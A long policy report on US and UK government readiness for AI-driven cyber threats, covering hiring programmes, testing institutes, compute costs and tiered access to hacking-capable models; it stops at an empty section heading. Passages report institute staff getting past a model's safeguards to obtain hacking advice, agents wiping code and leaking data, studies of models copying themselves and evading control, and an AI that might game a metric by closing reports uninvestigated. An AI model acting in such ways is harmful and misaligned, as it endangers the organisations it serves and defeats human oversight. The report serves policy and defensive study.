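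Hiring has moved in the same direction. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category.

Testing AI models before agencies use them in high-stakes work is one of the measures that mainly reduce risk. Vaintrob would first hire testers, obtain secure computing and practise on earlier models, and only later make the tests compulsory, because she expects agencies to drop rules they don't have the staff to follow, especially in a crisis. Agencies already struggle to follow rules in normal times. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or ways to appeal. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had safeguards they didn't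 report.

Specialists could speed up adoption at the agencies that matter most in a crisis by breaking each agency's main work into tasks, defining success for each task and building early tools. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one task might be to work out whether a newly reported flaw affects any federal computers. Staff could test a tool for this on past cases where they know the answer. The specialists would need to define success carefully, because if the agency counts closed reports, an AI system may learn to close them without investigating.

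### Plans for a government that stays behind

Since adoption may remain slow whatever anyone recommends, Vaintrob also proposes two sets of contingency plans.

The plan for a sudden rush centres on standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could bring in quickly. Agencies might borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers temporary staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. The teams would have ready-to-use monitoring tools, current assessments of the main suppliers and written procedures for installing AI fast but carefully. At the benefits agency in the earlier example, they could start with a network monitor they had already tested and a list of actions it must not take without approval.

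Much of this would have to happen before the emergency. The experts would need security clearances and practice working with someone who understands the agency's old databases. The Act also doesn't cover ordinary companies, where many AI specialists work, so those people would need another way to join. One critic who likes the idea wants a clearer account of when such a team would prevent a catastrophe. The team would probably help most in a crisis that lasts for weeks and where the main shortage is expertise, but it could do little about an attack that is over in hours.

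The other option is to plan for a federal government that never catches up. Independent auditors could test AI models, with or without official authority. State governments and new institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands could take on some of the work, and safety researchers could help AI companies write and coordinate their own rules. These substitutes have less power than the federal government. A private auditor with no legal authority can examine only what a company agrees to show, so such audits work worst for the companies that most need checking.

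Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses whose origin is known. Using contractors may be the quickest way to get a working system, but an agency that leaves all the expertise with its contractor can't easily tell whether the system is good.

### Dependence and political will

Some critics worry that officials who rely on AI every day will hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it. A government that used a common office program for everything, for example, would find it very hard to ban that program if it turned out to be dangerous. Vaintrob shares this concern and suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. She also argues that a government with its own experts is harder for a supplier to influence. Both steps would help, but the government would still have an interest in keeping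 its own systems running.

Critics also say that AI regulation is weak because politicians don't want it, and that better tools won't change their minds. Supporters of faster adoption usually answer that government needs both the will and the ability to regulate, because a law requiring safety tests achieves little if officials can't tell whether a company has done them. That is a good reason to equip regulators, but a weak one for adopting AI everywhere. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Even if the estimate is right, it is little evidence of how the department would perform in an emergency.

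### What can go wrong in use

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes the kind of harm that hasty adoption could multiply, though it was not written in reply to Vaintrob. People have caused security breaches by following an AI tool's directions. AI agents have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. Most of these incidents were small and mainly hurt the organisations responsible for them.

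Jackson expects accidents to continue even at careful organisations. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when a system has many interacting parts, two minor failures can combine in a way its designers never imagined. If the parts are also tightly linked, with little spare time or capacity, the damage spreads before the operators understand it. Organisations are now adding fast-acting AI agents to systems that already have both features. An agent that manages supplies might order thousands of a part instead of one, and the supplier's own agents might start filling the order immediately.

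Some precautions are simple, such as a cap on the number of orders an agent can place in an hour. Others cost more, such as keeping a way to run essential services without AI, which Jackson recommends. An emergency service would have to maintain its older communications and train people to use them, even if it rarely needed them.

Another common safeguard is to have a person approve an AI agent's actions, but this takes staff. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called human approval "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources. Rojas would let agents work alone only with minimal access, on well-analysed networks and under continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people involved. The Agriculture case suggests that losing staff can push agencies to automate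 quickly, even without a sudden crisis.

### Is gradual adoption safer?

Vaintrob says that gradual adoption is "significantly safer" than a rapid expansion. Her reasons are plausible, but she offers no data comparing the two. Ignoring the benefits of having the systems sooner, early adoption reduces total harm if it causes less harm than the experience gained from it is expected to prevent. That expected amount is the chance of a rushed rollout by an unprepared agency, times the harm the rollout would cause, times the share of that harm the experience would prevent. If there is a 50% chance of a rush and experience would prevent a fifth of the harm, early adoption has to cause less than a tenth of the harm of a rushed rollout.

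Experience prevents harm only if agencies learn from it, and the evidence on that is discouraging. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, which their policies didn't require. All four agreed to change this. Individual staff no doubt learned things that nobody wrote down, but years of using a chatbot to summarise documents may teach an agency little about supervising an agent that can change its network settings.

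Adopting AI at an ordinary pace can also do great harm. Brookings points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia. Dutch tax officials, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government. The Australian government used an automated scheme to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people didn't owe. Both failures went on for years, so time alone didn't lead officials to correct the mistakes.

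Waiting can also have advantages. Jackson argues that late adopters may learn from early adopters' mistakes and get more mature technology. In his illustration, a late adopter whose accidents do 5% less damage can eventually overtake an early one. Assume that AI brings each adopter benefits worth 100 a year and that the late adopter starts two years behind. If the early adopter loses 90 a year to accidents, the late one catches up in total net benefit about six and a half years after the early one started. If the early adopter loses 50 a year, it takes 42 years. A late adopter therefore catches up within a reasonable time only when accidents cancel out most of the benefit. Even six years could be too long for a government that needs its defences to work when an attack comes.

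On this evidence, the case for moving faster is strongest for groundwork that does little harm, such as documenting databases, recruiting testers, sharing security reviews and practising with manual backups. It is much weaker for systems that decide who gets benefits or whom the police investigate, because early adoption can cause serious harm there and most agencies haven't fully reported their safeguards.

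Researchers could test this with better records. The government could record how long each agency spent testing a system, whether it installed the system in an emergency, and what went wrong afterwards. Some entries in the federal lists have no unique identifier, so researchers can't reliably follow a system from one year to the next. Even if good records showed that emergency projects fail more often, the reason might simply be that they involve harder problems.

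An exercise would avoid that difficulty. Organisers could give several agencies the same unfamiliar AI agent, with the same hidden faults, and a few days to prepare it for a simulated attack. They could then compare how many faults each agency found before switching the agent on. If agencies with years of AI experience did no better than beginners, the argument for early deployment would be much weaker.

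## Can governments get enough skilled people and computing power in time?

Stopping an AI system that is loose on a government network takes specialists and computing power, and governments need months or years to get either. Since 2025 the US government has lost much of its technical workforce and then tried to recruit engineers quickly. Britain has put its money into a single specialist institute.

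### Tech Force

The main American hiring program is Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. It hires engineers, data scientists and AI specialists, mostly early in their careers, for up to two years. Smith (2025) reported pay of $150,000 to $200,000, with no degree or minimum experience required. At the launch, OPM named 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, and said senior managers from industry would work with the recruits.

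The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted to recruit about 1,000 people a year for Tech Force, with the first full group in place by September 2026. In mid-November about 500 were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Most of the delay came at the start. In May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and by June about 60 had. The program has since added nearly 90 people a month, which is close to the planned yearly rate. If that pace holds, the first group will be complete around May 2027.

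*US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, predicted much of this. Tech Force uses a hiring authority that skips the usual ranking of applicants, but recruits still go through normal security clearance, which takes two to six months or more. Agencies also have to pay the recruits from their own budgets. At $175,000 each, the middle of the advertised range, 1,000 people would cost $175 million a year in salaries alone, and an agency that had already committed its budget would have to cut something else.

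The older Presidential Management Fellows program shows how such an arrangement can fail. OPM selected finalists and agencies then decided whom to hire, but over ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests that an $8,000 fee for each hire discouraged agencies, and that some candidates gave up waiting. It recommends that Tech Force get dedicated funding from Congress and perhaps use a matching system like the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals, so that small agencies don't lose every candidate to famous ones.

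It also recommends interim clearances, which let people start work while the full investigation continues. Some of these people will fail the investigation after they have already seen sensitive material. Agencies could limit the damage by starting recruits on less sensitive systems, and LawAI thinks agencies may be overestimating the risk.

Five hundred people is a good result by the standards of earlier programs. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 in a year, and the US Digital Corps, another program for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. But whether Tech Force prepares the country for an autonomous threat depends more on what its members do than on how many there are. LawAI found that the program concentrates on modernising old computer systems, and that its listed projects don't explicitly include testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.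 Modernisation helps, since agencies can't protect systems they don't understand, but an engineer who has spent a year building a benefits website will need more training before searching a network for a hostile AI agent.

The short terms are also a problem because someone who waits six months for full access to a sensitive system loses a quarter of a two-year term, and will leave soon after learning how the system works. LawAI proposes letting people who complete the program take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. That would cost little and could keep experienced people in government, though agencies would still have to offer work and pay that made them want to stay.

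### War Force

War Force is the Pentagon's branch of Tech Force. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes engineers who would work with military units and install AI, automation and data systems for them. Applicants must be US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the advertised job pays at least $125,776 and that the appointment lasts at most two years.

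The War Force campaign aims to recruit hundreds of engineers. Terrill compares this with the department's losses. Its civilian workforce fell by nearly 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, and it reportedly lost about 7,600 IT workers. Hiring 500 people would replace about one in fifteen of those IT workers. The comparison is rough, because a specialist in frontier models may do more for AI defence than several people who repaired office computers. But some of those who left knew how the department's older systems fit together, and newcomers can't quickly replace that knowledge.

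War Force is also meant to make the military better at fighting, so only part of its work will protect people from AI systems. An engineer who automates a unit's supply orders speeds up adoption, but also gives an attacker another automated system to interfere with.

### The cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, so it would probably be among the first agencies to respond to an AI-driven attack. According to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), it has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its staff, since the start of 2025. State and local officials and industry leaders told one senator that the agency had become less responsive.

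CISA's acting director planned to hire about 300 people. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that by September 2026 the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 to rebuild core teams. These prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Even if all of them start, they will replace only about a quarter of the people who left.

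The administration's plans also conflict. Greig reports that its 2027 budget proposal would remove nearly 900 more positions and cut more than $700 million. The proposal can hurt recruitment even if Congress rejects it, because an engineer with another offer has good reason to avoid an agency that might abolish the job within a year.

Nobody has published a good measure of how much protection the country lost. The Democratic members of Congress who asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate wrote that little is known about how CISA replaced the departing staff's knowledge. They oppose the administration, but the size of the cuts isn't disputed. AI tools could do some of the departed staff's work, such as sorting reports of new flaws, but they are less help when a water company needs to speak to someone it knows and trusts during an attack.

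### Testing bodies in the US and Britain

A small division of the US Commerce Department is responsible for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year. If each specialist costs $250,000 with benefits, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute.

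CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily. In November, the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

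Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could change or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Establishing the center in law would be a more lasting solution. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to do this and authorise funding. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

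Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the center's annual budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of public money. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

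The New York Times reports that AISI has used its funding to find major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its staff needed about six hours to make one OpenAI model give hacking advice despite its safeguards. They also test whether models can complete long attacks, including a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. They study whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help and evade attempts to control them, two of the abilities an autonomous threat would need.

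Recruitment is hard in Britain too. Most AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. That salary is near the top of the Tech Force range, so pay alone can't explain why AISI has been more successful than its American counterpart. A clear mission, stable funding and the chance to work with leading researchers probably helped, though nobody has tested which mattered most. AISI also started earlier, in 2023, when fewer governments were looking for the same people.

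AISI is still a limited example for other countries to follow. It has no power to regulate companies and doesn't learn how they train their leading models. It also doesn't protect hospitals or power stations, so Britain could have excellent warnings about a dangerous model but too few people to act on them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is a coordinating body rather than a team of engineers. According to *Trump Forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate Federal Efforts* (Edwards, 2026), it will handle the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

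Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of OPM. NBC News reported that Clayton is in charge. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton will also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

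The group could be useful in a crisis. Kupor runs Tech Force and Michael promotes War Force, so they might get engineers to a struggling agency faster than the agency could by itself. But Edwards describes no staff, budget or emergency powers for the group. The president's stated aim was to keep America ahead in the technology, which is different from preparing for its failures. The group also comes after an accord in which six technology companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

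### What a government needs compute for

Governments need computing power partly to test models. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing power testers use, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed given a day, so testers who stop after an hour could wrongly record the model as safe.

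Suppose one long attempt at an attack costs $500. Testers need around 100 attempts at each kind of attack to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points. Testing one model on 40 kinds of attack would therefore cost $2 million, a fifth of CAISSI's annual funding. Several companies release new models each year, so a center with that budget would have to run fewer or shorter tests, or depend on the companies for computing.

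Defensive AI agents use compute for as long as they run, and an agency can't switch off its network monitor when the monthly budget runs out. Classified work needs its own machines, since officials can't send secret records to an ordinary commercial service. An emergency could also sharply increase demand. For example, if an AI agent entered hundreds of government networks, investigators might want to examine all of them in the same week.

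### Public supercomputers and private ones

Governments already own powerful computers, but most of them are used for science or nuclear weapons work. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 processors. It is in a secure building and has staff who have security clearances. A government could interrupt such simulations in an emergency, but a machine built for physics would need different software and retrained staff to run AI agents well.

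The largest American public program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin in November 2025. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department is building new machines with technology companies. One of them, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia processors.

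The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing, data and models that they couldn't otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has since set up an operations center for it, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A separate NSF program offers $100 million for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). That is at most $10 million per hub if they share it equally.

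Britain's best-known public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors and cost £225 million. The government also plans to spend up to £750 million on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In 2025, it promised to expand the country's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

| Public program | Size or money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | About 44,000 processors; $600 million | Nuclear weapons simulation |
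| Solstice, US | 100,000 processors planned | Science |
| National AI Research Resource, US | $2.6 billion over six years, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | Access for researchers |
| Regional hubs, US | $100 million | Access for researchers |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 processors; £225 million | AI research |

AI companies have far larger computing budgets. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or $20 million an hour, so the regional hubs' entire budget would cover about five hours. The full proposal for the National AI Research Resource, at about $430 million a year, was about 1/400 of OpenAI's yearly average. Commitments can shrink, though, and the companies use most of their computing to train new models or serve customers, which a government defender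 doesn't have to do.

A government therefore doesn't need to match the companies. A testing program that spent $2 million on each of 50 models a year would cost $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget but well within what governments already spend on supercomputers. Access is a more urgent problem than money, because researchers in other fields get priority on most public machines. When Britain founded AISI, it addressed this by promising the institute priority access to national AI computing.

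### Buying now or waiting

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applies to a defensive task costing $100 million today, such as searching a country's most important software for flaws, the same work would cost about $8 million next year. A finance ministry could reasonably argue for waiting.

Whether to wait depends on how dangerous the delay is. At Epoch AI's rate, the price falls by about 19% a month, so waiting saves a lot in the first few months and much less in later ones.

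| Time waited | Cost of the work | Saved by waiting one more month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $19 million |
| 6 months | $28 million | $5.3 million |
| 12 months | $7.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 24 months | $0.6 million | $0.1 million |

The government should buy once the expected harm from waiting another month exceeds the savings. Suppose the work would prevent an attack that has a 10% chance of happening each year and would do $1 billion of damage. A month's delay then costs about $8 million in expected harm, and the best time to buy is in about four months. If the attack would do $10 billion of damage, a month's delay costs about $83 million and the government should buy immediately.

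Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the government doesn't have to buy everything at once. If the $100 million would cover 1,000 programs at equal cost, the government could spend $5 million now to examine the 50 whose failure would do the most harm, and examine the rest when the price falls.

Epoch AI's estimate also applies only to a fixed level of ability, and defenders may need a better search to keep up with attackers who use newer models. Testing new models can't wait for lower prices either, because the results are most useful before or soon after release, when the models usually cost the most to run.

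Much of the fall in the cost of a given task comes from better models and software, which can run on computers the government already owns. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and software accounts for the rest of the 13-fold fall, a computer bought today could do about nine times as much useful work after a year. This estimate is optimistic because some of the fall may come from companies accepting lower profits, and the newest models may need newer processors or be unavailable to run on government machines. Even so, the government's computers lose value much more slowly than the price of a given task falls.

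### What to secure early

Electricity and buildings take the longest to arrange. A site with 100,000 AI processors might need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes use, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. A site for classified work also needs guards, isolated networks and official approval. Most of this work stays useful when processors improve, so a government could build the site first and leave some space empty, though it may end up paying for capacity it never uses.

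Governments may do better to rent processors for emergencies than to own them. Suppose 10,000 processors cost $3 an hour each to rent and $40,000 each to buy and install. Renting them for a month would cost about $22 million, while buying them would cost $400 million. Renting is cheaper unless the government would use them continuously for more than a year and a half. But rented processors might not be available during an attack, because private customers would also want extra computing and the supplier might be a victim.

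A government can reduce that risk by agreeing with suppliers in advance how much computing each will provide, how quickly and at what price. Contracts with two suppliers in different regions would protect it if one failed. A standby fee of 10% of the rental price would cost about $26 million a year for the 10,000 processors in the example. The government would have to decide whether that protection was worth more than another hundred specialists.

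Governments may also want a legal right to computing power ahead of other customers. Congress gave American presidents similar power over industrial orders in the Defense Production Act of 1950, during the Korean War. Using such a power for computing would raise harder questions, because moving a hospital's records system off a data centre to make room for investigators could do more harm than the attack. Officials need to decide before an attack which customers they must never displace.

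Governments also need to have staff in place early, because staff, unlike compute, don't get cheaper over time. Better AI may reduce the number of analysts an agency needs, but someone with a clearance still has to start the emergency machines, give the AI agents access to damaged networks and decide when to stop them. A standby contract is of little use if the only people who could use it are still waiting for clearances.

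## Should defenders get the strongest models before everyone else?

Emergency staff and computing power achieve more with the best available models. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let selected defenders use models with strong hacking abilities earlier than other customers, or with fewer restrictions, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. Success depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly defenders can use it.

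### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, popularised the term "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. The buffer is the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and almost anyone being able to get the same ability. Few people have such a model at first because it is expensive to build, but costs then fall. Toner argued that preventing this spread permanently would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and software, and thought it more realistic to use the buffer to prepare.

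In an earlier paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why there is an interval between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. As developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, more people can afford to build a model of any given ability. The companies with the most compute can also build better models than before. Those companies therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first and stay ahead while older abilities spread.

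Suppose the first model with a certain hacking ability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls threefold each year. A group with $10 million could train its own after about four years, or after two if the cost falls tenfold each year. Most attackers won't have to wait that long, because they can use an equally capable model as soon as any company publishes one. Someone could also steal the original, or train a cheaper model on its answers (distillation).

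The lag between the best models and open-weight models is therefore a better guide to the buffer's length. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts it at about eight months, based on past trends. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the test, and an average of about three months in late 2025. On the METR trend, a model eight months behind handles tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can, while one three months behind handles tasks more than half as long. These estimates are for general ability, and hacking ability may spread faster or slower.

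### Have rivals caught up with Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. In June, the company predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

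That period began on December 2, 2026 and runs until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast. At least one rival seems to have caught up slightly early. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), the model built working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June, built 166 in the same test setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models differently, so these results don't show exactly how the two compare.

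One restricted model from OpenAI is still much less than Anthropic predicted. The more dangerous part of the forecast is a release without safeguards, which would give attackers the same tools. If open-weight models are eight months behind, they should reach the level of Mythos Preview in early December 2026. By then defenders with early access will have newer models, but any flaws they haven't fixed will be easier for others to find.

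### Managing access and promoting it

Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term "differential access" in a 2025 report. They define it as a strategy to "tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defense" by shaping who gets advanced AI cyber capabilities. The goal is to make the gap between defenders and attackers as large as possible. One way to do this is to keep attackers away from a model, which they call managing access. The other is promoting access, which means helping defenders get useful work out of it.

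Ee and Kraprayoon argue that Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on managing access, and that neither has a concrete plan for the organisations that need the most help. A hospital with access to a powerful model may end up with a list of flaws in software it didn't write and can't repair. They want a government-backed effort to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that suit those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them.

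They compare the buffer to a Covid lockdown, which saves lives only if people use the time to vaccinate. China kept the virus out for two years but vaccinated too few of its elderly, and many people died when the restrictions ended. A similar failure is possible in cybersecurity because AI currently speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. A developer has to test each patch for conflicts with other software, and a mistake can do serious damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

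### Direct access for a small group

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

A partner runs the model on its own code, or on open-source code it relies on, and checks which of the reported flaws are real. The partner then writes patches or reports the flaws to whoever maintains the software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners also agreed to share what they learned where they could.

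In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

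Choosing partners this way gets the most protection out of a small group. A company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals can protect all of them with one patch, if the hospitals install it. But 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those at risk. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It has also found that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than discovering them, which supports Ee and Kraprayoon's concern.

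### Results without the model

Anthropic next gave customers the model's results without letting them use the model itself. In August 2026 it added Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to Claude Security, a product that searches code for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer selects a collection of code, and Mythos searches it in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch.

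The reasoning is that a model is most dangerous when a user can steer it. Someone who receives only a finished patch can't ask the model for a program that exploits a flaw, as someone who writes the prompts might. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. This could help organisations without specialists, because they could keep using the tools they already have.

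The results are still dual-use. A thief with a customer account could submit a copy of an open-source library that hospitals use, and then exploit the flaws that the report lists. The thief would have to build the attack without Mythos, which is harder but not impossible. So sellers still need to check who their customers are and what code they submit.

### Three levels of vetting

Some defenders need to steer the model. For example, a company that tests a bank's security by trying to break in has to build real attacks. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program for such users and divided it into three tiers, which are described in *Cyber Verification Program*.

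| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
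| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access proves their identity with an official photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its security work, such as a professional accreditation, and declare that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and is moving the Glasswing members into that tier.

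The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks at different access tiers. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the program, 46 tasks for those with Defense Access, and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

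Two days of checks may be enough for the lowest tier, because a fraudster who gets in still can't do most of the attack work. On this test, the safeguards for Red Team Access didn't reduce the model's abilities. Protection in that tier depends on choosing the right organisations and catching misuse afterwards, so Anthropic keeps records of most members' use, though some organisations are exempt.

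### OpenAI's broader start

OpenAI began with a plan to verify large numbers of defenders, while Anthropic gave access to a much smaller group (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to specially approved users, also ran the exploit against the live website.

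GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly gave approved users a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, with roughly the same abilities. GPT-6 Cyber is both more permissive and much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so OpenAI has been more cautious with it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that at first only a small number of approved customers could use it. They came from the Red tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's security program. OpenAI had split Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI plans to extend access to everyone in the Red tier.

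The two companies now have similar access systems. OpenAI restricted access as its models became more capable, while Anthropic admitted more users as it developed better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already described this convergence in June.

### The executive order

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gives the US government a part in these decisions. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which it calls "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests.

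If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part to create a licensing system.

The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, although accounts often describe them as early access before a general release. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long those partners have the model before the public does, so a water company on the list might get a long head start or almost none.

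An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), the White House withdrew that draft hours before a planned signing in May, reportedly because of objections that it could weaken American leadership in AI.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA within 30 days. AI companies and infrastructure operators can use it to divide up the search for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches are most urgent. Without coordination, ten companies might report the same flaw to one volunteer maintainer while nobody checks other software.

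CISA must also issue directives for protecting civilian agencies and help defenders get AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is a lot of work for CISA, which has lost almost a third of its staff.

### What the government has put in place

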